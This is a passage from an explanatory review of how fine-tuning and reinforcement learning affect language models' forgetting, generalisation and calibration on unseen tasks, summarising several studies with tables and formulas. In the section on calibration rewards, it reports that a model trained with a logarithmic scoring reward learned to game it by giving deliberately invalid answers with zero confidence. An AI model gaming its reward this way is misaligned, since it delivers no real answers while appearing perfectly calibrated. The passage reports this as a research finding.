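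Even a harmful change could therefore look like an improvement in the base model. If a change made the model choose at random, it would get about 25% of the selected LogiQA questions right, since they have four options, and about 50% of the selected PIQA questions, which have two. The gains in the table are no larger than that. Some gains on the original five tests are larger, such as 56 points on SciQ for the larger model, but those questions were also used to identify the features.

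Shi and colleagues do not report a control that changes the same number of randomly chosen features by the same amount. They also do not report how the interventions affect questions that the base model already answered correctly. All seven tests are multiple choice, so the common features might help a model select an option rather than reason in general. The study shows that RL on mathematics changed something that matters for several other tests, but it does not establish that this is a general reasoning skill.

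### What a test needs in order to separate the two

Suppose a developer has tuned a model on mathematics and wants to know whether it can now judge if one sentence implies another. The test should include cases where the likely shortcut and the intended rule give different answers, ideally in matched pairs like the two sentences about the judge and the actor. A model that relies on word overlap gets exactly one answer right in each pair. It scores 50% if the developer marks each answer separately, but 0% if both answers in a pair must be right. Random guessing scores 25% under the stricter rule.

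The developer also needs to change the question while keeping the sentences. If the new question is whether the two sentences use mostly the same words, the model should say yes for both items in the pair. If it gives the same answers as before, it isn't using the instruction. When the definition is missing or wrong, any solved examples in the prompt should not reveal the task, and vice versa. Otherwise, the test will have the same gap as Kung and Peng's.

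To tell whether fine-tuning improved the model's skill or only taught it the answer format, the developer should restrict both the untuned and the tuned model to the permitted answers and compare both with random guessing. The comparison should include every question, even those the untuned model already got right. The developer should also repeat the training with several random seeds, because a single run can do unusually well or badly by chance, as happened with BERT.

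Finally, the developer needs to test the model on harder problems of the same kind, with longer sentences or more steps, and check its working as well as its answers. Pang and Wang's model would have passed a test that only used new functions. Its weakness appeared only when the problems were too long for guessing to work.

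## Can fine-tuning damage abilities the model already had?

Fine-tuning can weaken an ability the base model had, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A fine-tuned model can therefore fail at a task even if it hasn't learned a shortcut. But a lower score on an unrelated task doesn't always mean the model has lost an ability. Ren and colleagues saw such a dip early in training, and it came partly from answers that hit the length limit.

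### How a new output layer distorts the features

Image classifiers and older language models such as BERT have two parts. The first turns the input into features, which are numbers that describe it. The second, called the output layer, turns the features into an answer. Pretraining trains the first part, but a new classification task usually needs a new output layer, which starts with random weights. The developer can train only this layer or fine-tune the whole network.

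Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, explain how fine-tuning the whole network can do harm. They analyse a simple network that computes $v^\top B x$, where the matrix $B$ turns the input $x$ into features and the vector $v$ is the output layer. If the rows of $X$ are the training inputs and $y$ holds the right answers, the gradient of the squared error with respect to $B$ is

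$$\nabla_B = 2v\,(XB^\top v - y)^\top X.$$

The harm comes about in three steps:

1. A random $v$ gives wrong answers, so the error in brackets is large. Training then changes $B$ considerably while it is still correcting $v$.
2. The gradient ends in $X$. In any direction $u$ that the training inputs don't cover, $Xu = 0$, so the features $Bu$ stay as they were.
3. Training stops once $v$ fits the changed features. In the uncovered directions the features are still the old ones, and $v$ doesn't fit them.

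Suppose, for example, that the right answer is $x_1 + x_2$, and the pretrained feature is $b_1x_1 + b_2x_2$ with $b_1 = b_2 = 1$, so the ideal output weight is $v = 1$. In every training input, $x_2 = 0$. Training only $v$ gives $v = 1$, and the model is right on every input. If the developer instead trains $v$, $b_1$ and $b_2$ together in tiny steps from $v = 0$, the quantity $v^2 - b_1^2$ stays constant and training ends at $v \approx 0.79$ and $b_1 \approx 1.27$. Their product is 1, so the model is right on the training inputs. But $b_2$ is still 1, so for the input $(0, 1)$ the model outputs 0.79 instead of 1. If training started from $v = 2$, it would output 1.82.

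For networks of this kind, Kumar and colleagues prove a lower bound on the error outside the training directions. When the pretrained features are good, the bound grows with the mismatch between the initial output layer $v_0$ and the ideal one $v_\star$,

$$\varphi^2 = \big|(v_0^\top v_\star)^2 - (v_\star^\top v_\star)^2\big|.$$

The bound holds throughout training, so stopping early doesn't remove the problem. A better remedy is to train the output layer first, with the features frozen, and then fine-tune the whole network, so the error is already small when the features start to change.

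The researchers tested this on image classifiers with ten distribution shifts. In one, the model learned from sketches and then had to recognise the same kinds of object in photographs, clip art and paintings. The table shows average accuracy in per cent.

| What the developer trains | Data like the training data | Ten shifted datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Output layer only | 82.9 | 66.2 |
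| Output layer first, then whole network | 85.7 | 68.9 |

Full fine-tuning was on average 2.2 points more accurate than training only the output layer on familiar data, but 6.9 points less accurate on shifted data. The loss was largest in the test with sketches, where full fine-tuning reached 55.5% accuracy and training only the output layer reached 79.7%. Full fine-tuning did better on two datasets built to closely resemble the training data, and in a test with poorer pretrained features, where it had less to damage.

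Measurements of the features only partly support the theory. On one dataset of animal pictures, full fine-tuning moved the features by an average of 0.0188 for images like those in training and 0.0167 for shifted ones. The theory does predict less movement for shifted images, but in the simple network, features don't move at all in directions the training data doesn't cover. Training the output layer first cut both movements to about a seventeenth or less, which is better evidence that this remedy works for the proposed reason.

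All ten shifts change the images but keep the task the same, so they belong on the second step of the ladder. The results show that fine-tuning can lose the benefit of good features, but not what happens on an unseen task family.

A classifier can also appear to have lost an ability when only its output scores are miscalibrated. *Fine-Tuning is Fine, if Calibrated* (2024) examines classifiers that were fine-tuned on only some of the classes they knew and seemed to forget the rest. But after their output scores were adjusted, they recognised the other classes no worse than before fine-tuning, and often better.

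### Language models that keep their output layer

The theory fits current language models less well. A model such as Qwen or Llama does every task by predicting tokens, so fine-tuning can reuse the pretrained output layer, which already fits the features. Without a random output layer, the initial mismatch $\varphi$ may be small, in which case the bound no longer guarantees damage. The remedy of training the new output layer first doesn't directly apply either, because there is no new layer.

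Fine-tuning can damage abilities a model already had. In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used supervised fine-tuning to teach Qwen3-4B-Instruct facts about 200 invented authors. The model's accuracy on questions about these authors rose from 53.5% to 83.5%, but its average score on four general tests fell by 9.6 points. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 19.6 points.

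Here the large early errors came from unfamiliar facts instead of a random output layer. Prashant and colleagues prove that, for small steps, the forgetting in one training step is at most roughly proportional to $\eta\sqrt{L}$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $L$ the current training loss. They therefore set

$$\eta = \frac{\kappa}{\sqrt{L}},$$

with $\kappa$ a constant, so that the model takes small steps while the examples are still surprising and larger ones later. With this schedule, the model reached 83.3% on the new facts and its general average rose by 0.1 points. On Llama-3-8B, the schedule reduced the average loss from 9.0 points to 1.2. A small learning rate throughout also limited forgetting, but the Qwen model then reached only 65.8% on the new facts.

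The proof gives only an upper limit on forgetting, so the experiments are the stronger evidence. They suggest that one part of the older account still applies, namely that large errors at the start of training can change a model in ways that harm its other abilities.

### Distance from the starting model

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, offer an account that needs no new output layer. They propose that forgetting depends on how far the model's answers on the new task move from those of the starting model. Let $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the starting model gives answer $y$ to input $x$, and $\pi(y \mid x)$ the probability after fine-tuning. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, averaged over inputs from the new task $\tau$:

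$$D = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \tau}\left[\sum_y \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}\right].$$

$D$ is zero if nothing has changed, and large if the fine-tuned model has almost ruled out answers that the starting model favoured. Measuring it requires no data from the old tasks.

Two fine-tuned models can be equally accurate but at very different distances from the starting model. Suppose a question has two acceptable answers, A and B, and one wrong answer. The starting model gives A 60% of the time, B 20% and the wrong answer 20%. If fine-tuning reduces the wrong answer to 1% and keeps the ratio of A to B, the distance is 0.43 (with natural logarithms). If the training examples always give B, and the fine-tuned model answers B 98% of the time and A and the wrong answer 1% each, the distance is 2.74.

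RL tends to produce the first outcome because it reinforces correct answers the model already gives. SFT can produce the second if its examples favour B.

In the main experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools. They trained dozens of versions with different settings, by SFT or by GRPO without a penalty on distance, and tested them on six unrelated benchmarks. As accuracy on the new task rose, the scores on these benchmarks barely changed with RL but fell with SFT, most sharply after training on mathematics. SFT on the chemistry questions also caused forgetting in larger versions of the model, with 7 and 14 billion parameters.

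To compare possible causes of forgetting, the researchers used a small network that they could train hundreds of times. It had already learned to recognise items of clothing, and they measured forgetting as the loss of that skill. They then trained it to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones, accepting any even digit as the answer for an even image and any odd digit for an odd one. A curve based on $D$ explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. Measures of change in the parameters explained 34% to 58%, and changes in the activations explained 52% to 55%. For the language models, the curve based on $D$ explained 71%.

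On the digit task, the researchers could test more than correlation, because they could calculate the fully correct set of answers closest to the starting model. SFT on those answers caused less forgetting than RL did, so RL's advantage must come from the answers it learns and not from the algorithm itself.

The mathematical argument is less complete. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, RL finds the correct solution closest to the starting model. But neural networks don't generally meet those conditions, and the proof uses the KL divergence with $\pi$ and $\pi_0$ swapped. The swap may matter little in the small network, where the swapped version explained 93% of the variation.

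### Later tests of the distance account

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) also found that SFT causes more forgetting than RL, in four Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. In one comparison, they had each model answer the training questions once and used its correct answers for SFT. This still caused more forgetting than RL for a similar gain, even though the model had written the answers itself. Generating new answers at the start of each pass through the data reduced forgetting substantially, probably because the model changes during training and a fixed set of answers gradually stops being typical of what it would write.

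Distance between outputs has predicted forgetting less reliably outside the original experiments. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) reports a moderate positive correlation between the two on one dataset and often a negative one on another. Each correlation rests on only six trained models, so this is more a reason for caution than a refutation. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) also finds that distance doesn't fully predict forgetting. In its tests on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, RL preserved more of the model's internal circuits than SFT did, but learned the new task more slowly.

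Keeping the fine-tuned model close to the original reduces forgetting. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that LoRA, a method that freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of added ones, still caused heavy forgetting on its own. Adding a sufficiently strong penalty on KL divergence almost eliminated the forgetting, but the model learned the new task somewhat less well. Combining the penalty with replay, which mixes in data that stand in for the original training data, worked best.

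Any rule that keeps a model close to where it started can also limit what it learns from new examples. Gu, Niu and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Should SFT Learn?* that a token to which the model assigns a low probability may be a bad fit, or may be exactly what the example is meant to teach. The new facts about the invented authors are an example of the second case. Prashant and colleagues tried four methods that give less weight to surprising text, and three of them left Qwen's accuracy on those facts below 63%.

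### Forgetting and calibration

Fine-tuning can also make a model's confidence less reliable. He, Chen and Zhu (2023), in *Preserving Pre-trained Features Helps Calibrate Fine-tuned Language Models*, studied RoBERTa, a relative of BERT that learned to fill in hidden words. Before fine-tuning, its ECE on that task was between 0.03 and 0.08 on seven datasets. They then fine-tuned it to recognise paraphrases. After three passes through the training data, its average confidence was nearly 100% on Wikipedia passages that had nothing to do with paraphrases.

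The table compares ways of preserving what the model learned in pretraining. It shows the expected calibration error (ECE) for three tasks, on datasets from a different source than the training data. In the last row, the model kept training to predict hidden words in pretraining text, with a KL penalty for departing from the original model's predictions.

| Method | Implication | Paraphrases | Common sense |
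|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 0.041 | 0.101 | 0.088 |
| LoRA | 0.017 | 0.086 | 0.044 |
| Penalty for changing the parameters | 0.009 | 0.080 | 0.082 |
| Continued word prediction | 0.012 | 0.013 | 0.052 |

On paraphrases, continued word prediction cut ECE by a factor of about eight, and accuracy stayed at about 86%. This supports the idea that forgetting contributes to overconfidence, but other causes must matter too. Mixup, which trains on blends of examples and isn't designed to preserve features, had an ECE of only 0.019 on common sense. On the common-sense dataset used for training, LoRA raised ECE from 0.014 to 0.051. RoBERTa was given a new output layer for each task, so the results may not carry over to models that keep their original output layer.

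Preserving pretrained features can help only as far as those features suit the new data. Mohta and Raffel showed in *The impact of domain shift on the calibration of fine-tuned models* (2021) that pretraining improves calibration less when the fine-tuning data come from a different domain than the pretraining data. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) found that fine-tuned foundation models (large pretrained models) are much better calibrated on shifted images than models trained from scratch. These findings are compatible because the benefit can be large on average and still shrink for unusual data, such as scans from a rare medical instrument.

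Tests on recent language models confirm that fine-tuning often makes calibration worse. Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, found that calibration deteriorated significantly in various open models after instruction tuning. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares six base models with their instruction-tuned versions. On average, tuning raised accuracy by 3.7% and expected calibration error (ECE) by 13.1%.

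But fine-tuning can improve calibration when the starting model is poorly calibrated. In *SHIFT-JEV* (2026), two Qwen3 models began with average expected calibration errors of 0.289 and 0.182 on data unlike the training data. Fine-tuning alone lowered both to 0.126. Adding a KL penalty and temperature scaling, which divides the model's output scores by one fitted number, lowered them to 0.087 and 0.078. Fine-tuning improved the larger model's calibration even though its accuracy on the shifted data stayed at about 80%.

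The direction of the change can also depend on how long training lasts and how many examples it uses. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) reports large differences from one pass through the data to the next, and the kind of confidence that works best can change too. A developer who decides when to stop training by accuracy alone may therefore pick a model whose confidence is much less useful than it was one pass earlier.

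## How much does calibration worsen on unseen tasks, compared with accuracy?

A fine-tuned model is usually less accurate on unseen tasks than on its training tasks, and its expected calibration error (ECE) is usually higher. In most of the experiments below, ECE grows by a larger factor than the error rate. In percentage points, accuracy and ECE often worsen by similar amounts, and sometimes accuracy worsens more. Ordinary RLVR can also worsen calibration on unseen tasks without lowering accuracy there, but that effect is small and depends on how the researchers ask the model for its confidence.

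### Fine-tuned classifiers, 2019 to 2021

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran a large comparison of methods for estimating uncertainty under dataset shift, measuring the accuracy and calibration of image and text classifiers. They found that methods that adjust a model's confidence after training, such as temperature scaling, fell short on shifted data. Some methods that average over several models did surprisingly well across many tasks.

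Pretrained language models gave more encouraging results. Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on implication, paraphrase and common-sense tasks, then tested them on data from the same source and on harder data from other sources. Both models were well calibrated on the familiar data. On the unfamiliar data, their calibration error was up to 3.5 times lower than that of the baselines. RoBERTa did better than BERT, according to a summary in *Bag of Tricks for In-Distribution Calibration of Pretrained Transformers* (2023). Because the 3.5 figure compares different models on the same unfamiliar data, it doesn't measure how much worse BERT's or RoBERTa's calibration was there than on the familiar data.

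The model that is best calibrated on the training task may not be the best calibrated on other tasks. *On the Effects of Transformer Size on In- and Out-of-Domain Calibration* (2021) reports that smaller pretrained models were often better calibrated than larger ones on familiar data, but larger ones tended to be better calibrated on unfamiliar data.

Guo, Pasunuru and Bansal (2021), in *An Overview of Uncertainty Calibration for Text Classification*, report accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE) for the same models, so we can directly compare how much each worsens. They fine-tuned RoBERTa separately on eight tasks from GLUE, a collection of language tests, then tested five of the resulting models on other tasks of the same type. Average accuracy fell from 81.4% on the models' own tasks to 53.5% on the others, while average ECE rose from 0.058 to 0.193.

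Those averages cover tasks of different difficulty, so the table compares, on the same test data, models that differ only in their training task. MRPC and QQP are paraphrase tasks, and RTE, QNLI and WNLI are implication tasks.

| Test data | Accuracy, trained on the same task | ECE | Trained on another task | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC | 86.8 | 0.052 | QQP | 68.1 | 0.229 |
| QQP | 91.0 | 0.042 | MRPC | 68.3 | 0.195 |
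| RTE | 64.7 | 0.055 | QNLI | 56.8 | 0.299 |
| RTE | 64.7 | 0.055 | WNLI | 48.2 | 0.031 |
| QNLI | 92.3 | 0.041 | RTE | 55.4 | 0.084 |
| QNLI | 92.3 | 0.041 | WNLI | 50.1 | 0.012 |

On an unseen task, calibration can worsen about as much as accuracy, or three times as much. On MRPC, the model trained on QQP is 19 points less accurate than the model trained on MRPC, and its ECE is 18 points higher. On RTE, the model trained on QNLI is only 8 points less accurate than the one trained on RTE, but its ECE is 24 points higher.

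The lowest ECE in the table, 0.012, came from the model trained on WNLI, which reached only 55.6% accuracy on WNLI itself. It had learned very little, so its confidence probably stayed near 50%. On a two-way question with balanced answers, that confidence is well calibrated even though the predictions are little better than guesses. Leaving out this model's three tests raises the average ECE on other tasks from 0.193 to 0.240, so the published average understates how badly calibrated the models that had learned something were.

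Guo and colleagues also tried to reduce the calibration error on other tasks, but most of it remained. A variant of temperature scaling lowered the average ECE from 0.193 to 0.164, and averaging the predictions of two models lowered it to 0.166.

### A reward for honest confidence

These studies tested classifiers only on the kind of task they were trained on. Damani and colleagues trained models on HotpotQA and tested them on trivia, common sense, science and mathematics. They also changed the training reward, so their study tests whether good calibration, once learned, carries over to other kinds of task.

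They first altered HotpotQA so that the model would have reason to be unsure. Each question normally comes with two paragraphs that contain the answer, among others that don't. The researchers removed both from a third of the training questions and one from another third. The model could answer many of these questions only from memory or by guessing.

Because ordinary RLVR also rewards lucky guesses, Damani and colleagues proposed reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), in which the model writes an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with it, and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. With $z = 1$ for a correct answer and $z = 0$ for a wrong one, the reward is

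$$R = z - (q - z)^2.$$

This is correctness minus the Brier score of a single answer. A correct answer with full confidence scores 1, a wrong answer with full confidence scores −1, and a wrong answer with zero confidence scores 0.

One might worry that the model would learn to give answers that are certain to be wrong, because it could then report its confidence perfectly. Damani and colleagues prove that this doesn't pay. If an answer is correct with probability $p$, the expected Brier score is $(q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$, as shown earlier, so the expected reward is

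$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p - (q-p)^2 - p(1-p) = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

For any given answer, the average reward is highest at $q = p$, where it equals $p^2$. Since $p^2$ grows with $p$, the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and reporting that answer's actual chance of being right. For example, an answer with a 70% chance of being right earns 0.49 on average if the model reports 70%, but only 0.40 if it reports 100%. An answer with a 40% chance earns 0.16 on average if the model reports 40%.

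The logarithmic score is a proper scoring rule that lacks this second property. It penalises a report by $-\log q$ if the answer is right and $-\log(1-q)$ if it is wrong. An honest report then earns $p + p\log p + (1-p)\log(1-p)$ on average, which is negative whenever $p$ is between 0 and about 0.65. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0, so it beats an honest attempt at any question this hard.

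Damani and colleagues saw this happen in a small test where the model had to predict which of five outcomes would come next after seeing at most five earlier draws. With the logarithmic reward, it learned to give an invalid answer with zero confidence, so its accuracy was 0% and its ECE was 0.00. With the Brier reward, its accuracy was 34.4% and its ECE was 0.02. On HotpotQA, the logarithmic reward didn't cause this problem, though accuracy was slightly lower than with the Brier reward (59.5% against 62.1%).

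The theorem describes which response earns the highest average reward, but it doesn't guarantee that training will find that response. Even if a model learns to give it on HotpotQA, only tests on other tasks, such as science questions, can show whether the model still reports its confidence honestly there.

### HotpotQA and six other datasets

After training, the RLVR model answered 63.0% of HotpotQA questions correctly and the RLCR model 62.1%, so the calibration term barely reduced accuracy. On the six other datasets, the RLVR model averaged 53.9% and the RLCR model 56.2%, compared with 53.3% for the base model. The table compares their confidence. The separate classifier is a second 7-billion-parameter model that Damani and colleagues trained on the RLVR model's marked answers from HotpotQA.

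| Source of confidence | ECE, HotpotQA | ECE, other datasets | Brier score, other datasets | AUROC, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, stated | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| RLVR, stated | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLVR, answer-token probability | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| RLVR, separate classifier | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.58 |
| RLCR, stated | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

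The two methods that were well calibrated on HotpotQA, the classifier and RLCR, were much less so on the other datasets. The classifier's ECE rose from 0.07 to 0.24 and RLCR's from 0.03 to 0.21. Both were still far better calibrated than the RLVR model, whose stated confidence was between 90% and 100% for nearly all its answers. On the other datasets, the RLVR model's answers with a stated confidence between 80% and 90% were right only about 30% of the time.

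One question asked who received the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018. The answer is Annick Bricaud, but all three models answered incorrectly. The base model stated 95% confidence, the RLVR model 100% and the RLCR model 25%.

Averages over six such different datasets hide a good deal:

| Dataset | Accuracy: base | RLVR | RLCR | ECE: base | RLVR | RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 13.5 | 12.4 | 12.1 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.34 |
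| TriviaQA | 57.8 | 62.2 | 60.8 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.06 |
| CommonsenseQA | 88.6 | 90.8 | 91.3 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 39.5 | 39.5 | 41.5 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.16 |
| MATH-500 | 46.8 | 38.6 | 45.4 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.19 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 73.5 | 80.1 | 86.3 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

GPQA is the clearest case of calibration getting worse without a drop in accuracy. Accuracy stayed at exactly 39.5% after RLVR, but ECE rose from 0.51 to 0.60. On MATH-500, accuracy fell by 8 percentage points and ECE rose by 0.12, so much of the rise follows from the extra errors. On GSM8K, accuracy improved and calibration did not get worse.

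Damani and colleagues warn against reading the CommonsenseQA results as a success for RLVR and a failure for RLCR. The RLVR model's stated confidence is 85% to 100% on every dataset, and on this one it happens to be right 91% of the time. Its AUROC there is 0.50, so its confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. The RLCR model is underconfident on these easy questions, which gives it an ECE of 0.30, but its AUROC is 0.73.

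Suppose every answer from the RLVR model were given a confidence of 63%, the model's accuracy on HotpotQA. Based on the accuracies in the table, this constant would have an average ECE of 0.24 and an average Brier score of 0.26 on the six datasets. The separate classifier, a second language model, scored 0.24 and 0.27. Its confidence was therefore no better calibrated on unseen tasks than the constant, although it ranked answers slightly better than chance.

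Giving every RLCR answer a constant confidence of 62% would produce an ECE of 0.24 and a Brier score of 0.25, while RLCR's own confidences scored 0.21 on both. The improvement in ECE is small, but the better Brier score and the AUROC of 0.68 show that the model carried over some ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

### Training on mathematics, and other starting models

Damani and colleagues repeated the experiment with 15,000 mathematics problems. They tested the models on three mathematics datasets and on five others, including HotpotQA, which was now an unseen task. RLVR's accuracy fell from 72.9% on mathematics to 52.5% on the other datasets, and its ECE rose from 0.26 to 0.49. RLCR was about as accurate (72.7% and 50.9%), and its ECE rose from 0.10 to 0.25. The separate classifier's ECE was also 0.10 on mathematics, but it rose to 0.33 on the other datasets.

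They also ran both kinds of training on HotpotQA with two other starting models that their developers had already fine-tuned, OLMo-2-7B-Instruct (from the Allen Institute for AI) and Qwen3-8B. The next table shows how training changed each model's scores on datasets outside the training task, with accuracy in percentage points.

| Starting model and training data | RLVR: accuracy | RLVR: ECE | RLCR: accuracy | RLCR: ECE |
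|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | +0.6 | +0.06 | +2.9 | −0.19 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | +4.7 | +0.04 | +3.1 | −0.20 |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, HotpotQA | +3.0 | 0.00 | +1.5 | −0.28 |
| Qwen3-8B, HotpotQA | +2.7 | +0.01 | +2.8 | −0.11 |

RLVR raised ECE noticeably only for Qwen2.5-7B. For the other two models, accuracy improved slightly and calibration didn't change. RLCR lowered ECE in all four cases. Qwen3-8B trained with RLCR had a lower ECE on the unseen datasets (0.17) than on HotpotQA, the training task (0.23), so calibration doesn't always worsen on unseen tasks.

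After RLVR on mathematics, ECE was higher than the error rate, both on average across the other datasets (0.49 against 47.5%) and on HotpotQA (0.55 against 50.3%). This can't happen if a model is only ever overconfident, so some right answers must have come with low confidence. Damani and colleagues don't discuss this, and it may come from how they obtained the numbers rather than from real uncertainty.

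Another result from the mathematics runs shows that a formatting error can look like lost ability. The researchers gave one model a short round of supervised fine-tuning before RLCR, using 500 examples with uncertainty analyses written by DeepSeek-R1. This model had the best ECE on the unseen datasets, 0.18, but its accuracy there was only 43.8%, 4 points below the base model's. It often found the right answer in its reasoning and then wrote an unrelated number in the answer space. Adding a warning about this to the prompt raised accuracy to 49.8%, while ECE rose slightly to 0.21.

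### By ratio, in points and against the base model

"Calibration worsens more than accuracy" can mean that, from trained to unseen tasks, ECE grows by a larger factor than the error rate, or that it rises by more percentage points than accuracy falls. It can also mean that fine-tuning harms calibration on unseen tasks more than it harms accuracy. The table covers the first two meanings. Each growth factor is the figure for unseen tasks divided by the figure for trained ones.

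| Model and source of confidence | Growth of error rate | Growth of ECE | Accuracy lost, points | ECE gained, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, GLUE tasks | 2.5 | 3.3 | 28 | 14 |
| HotpotQA, RLVR, stated | 1.2 | 1.2 | 9 | 9 |
| HotpotQA, RLVR, classifier | 1.2 | 3.4 | 9 | 17 |
| HotpotQA, RLCR | 1.2 | 7 | 6 | 18 |
| Mathematics, RLVR, stated | 1.8 | 1.9 | 20 | 23 |
| Mathematics, RLVR, classifier | 1.8 | 3.3 | 20 | 23 |
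| Mathematics, RLCR | 1.8 | 2.5 | 22 | 15 |

Measured by ratio, calibration worsens more than accuracy in every row but one. However, the ratio is misleading for RLCR, which has the largest growth in the table because its ECE on HotpotQA was so low. Its ECE on the unseen datasets is still the lowest of any method in the HotpotQA rows. The factor of 7 is also imprecise, because an ECE that rounds to 0.03 can be anything from 0.025 to 0.035, which puts the factor between about 6 and 8.

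The evidence is mixed on whether calibration or accuracy worsens more in percentage points. After training on HotpotQA, ECE rose by clearly more than accuracy fell for the classifier and RLCR. After training on mathematics, ECE rose by slightly more than accuracy fell for both kinds of RLVR confidence, but accuracy fell by more for RLCR. Accuracy also fell by more on the GLUE tasks.

If an overconfident model keeps the same confidence on unseen tasks, its ECE rises by one point for each point of accuracy it loses. The RLVR model trained on HotpotQA, which states nearly 100% confidence everywhere, fits this pattern exactly. When ECE rises by less than accuracy falls, the model has usually lowered its confidence, but not by enough. The next section explains why confidence so often stays high.

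Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base model requires scores from before fine-tuning, and of the studies here, only Damani and colleagues report them. RoBERTa has no meaningful "before" scores on the GLUE tasks because its output layer is random until it is fine-tuned. Damani and colleagues' results for Qwen2.5-7B support the claim that calibration worsens more than accuracy under ordinary RLVR, since ECE rose while accuracy did not fall. Their results for the other two starting models barely support it, and their RLCR results contradict it.

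For a user deciding whether to trust an answer, the ECE on the new task matters more than any of these changes. An ECE of 0.21 means that the stated confidence differs from accuracy by 21 percentage points on average, which is too much for most decisions that depend on that confidence.

### How the measurement changes the result

Damani and colleagues asked the base model and the RLVR model for their confidence in different ways. They prompted the base model to analyse its confidence while reasoning and to state it along with the answer. They didn't mention confidence in the RLVR model's prompt, but after it had answered, they added a sentence asking for its confidence as a number from 0 to 100.

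With the longer prompt from RLCR, which asks for an analysis of possible mistakes, the same RLVR model had an ECE of 0.39 on the six unseen datasets, slightly better than the base model's 0.40, and an accuracy of 52.6%. The rise from 0.40 to 0.46 may therefore be due to the prompt as much as the training. RLCR's advantage over RLVR held with either prompt, since its ECE was 0.21 with the analysis and 0.26 without it.

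The rule for marking answers can also change between tasks. Damani and colleagues accepted a HotpotQA answer only if it matched the reference exactly, but had another language model judge answers to the trivia, common-sense and science questions. A stricter rule lowers accuracy and, for a model that always claims near-certainty, raises ECE by the same amount. If exact matching rejected some correct answers on HotpotQA, the true gap between trained and unseen tasks is larger than the published one.

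The number of bins affects ECE most when ECE is small. In the GLUE study, the model trained and tested on RTE has an ECE of 0.055 with ten bins and 0.112 with fifty. For the model trained on QNLI, the ECE on RTE rises only from 0.299 to 0.324. Going from ten bins to fifty therefore cuts the ratio between the two models' ECEs from 5.4 to 2.9, but the difference only from 24 points to 21, which is another reason to distrust ratios.

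Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, systematically studied the effect of measurement choices. They tested all 20 combinations of five instruction-tuned models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and four question-answering datasets. In each combination, they asked the model for its best guess and the probability that the guess was right. They then computed the answer's token probability, changing only the text before the answer and keeping the answer, the stated confidence and the mark for correctness fixed.

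The token probability of the answer (the geometric mean over its tokens) averaged 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answer. The average expected calibration error (ECE) was almost the same in the two cases, 0.309 and 0.308, but token confidence was below accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations with the bare question and above accuracy in all 20 with the original prompt.

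To compare the calibration of stated confidence and token probability, Kim and Kang subtracted the ECE of one from the ECE of the other. Changing the context moved this difference by 0.287 on average, while the average absolute difference with the bare question was 0.304. In 8 of the 20 combinations the sign changed, so the kind of confidence that had looked better calibrated now looked worse.

The context also changed how the token probability ranked the answers. Its AUROC rose from 0.568 to 0.757, while the AUROC of stated confidence stayed at 0.702 because the researchers kept the stated confidences fixed. Most of the change came from the instruction, and little came from the position of the answer. Even between two prompts that didn't ask for confidence, the measure with the lower ECE differed in 4 of the 20 combinations.

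Other choices mattered less or only in some contexts. Requiring answers to match the reference exactly, rather than just contain it, lowered accuracy by about 11 points on the three datasets where Kim and Kang compared the two rules. This changed the difference in ECE by 0.181 with the bare question, but by only 0.005 with the original prompt. With the original prompt, both kinds of confidence were already too high, so lower accuracy increased the ECE of both by similar amounts. Using a different formula to estimate ECE changed the difference by at most 0.027.

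The study doesn't compare trained tasks with unseen ones, but its results matter for that comparison. Suppose a model's accuracy falls from 60% on trained tasks to 40% on unseen ones, while its mean token confidence stays at the values above. With the original prompt, the gap between mean confidence and accuracy grows from 13 to 33 points, so calibration seems to get much worse. With the bare question, the gap for the same answers shrinks from 45 to 25 points, so calibration seems to improve.

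The effect is much smaller for multiple-choice questions. When Kim and Kang showed the models the options and had them reply with a letter, ECE shifted by less than 0.06 for four of the five models. Token confidence is therefore less sensitive to the prompt on tests such as MMLU than in free-form answers. However, Kim and Kang found that a correction fitted in one context did not carry over to another, so a threshold for accepting answers still needs to be checked under the prompt that will be used in practice.

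## Why does confidence stay high when accuracy falls?

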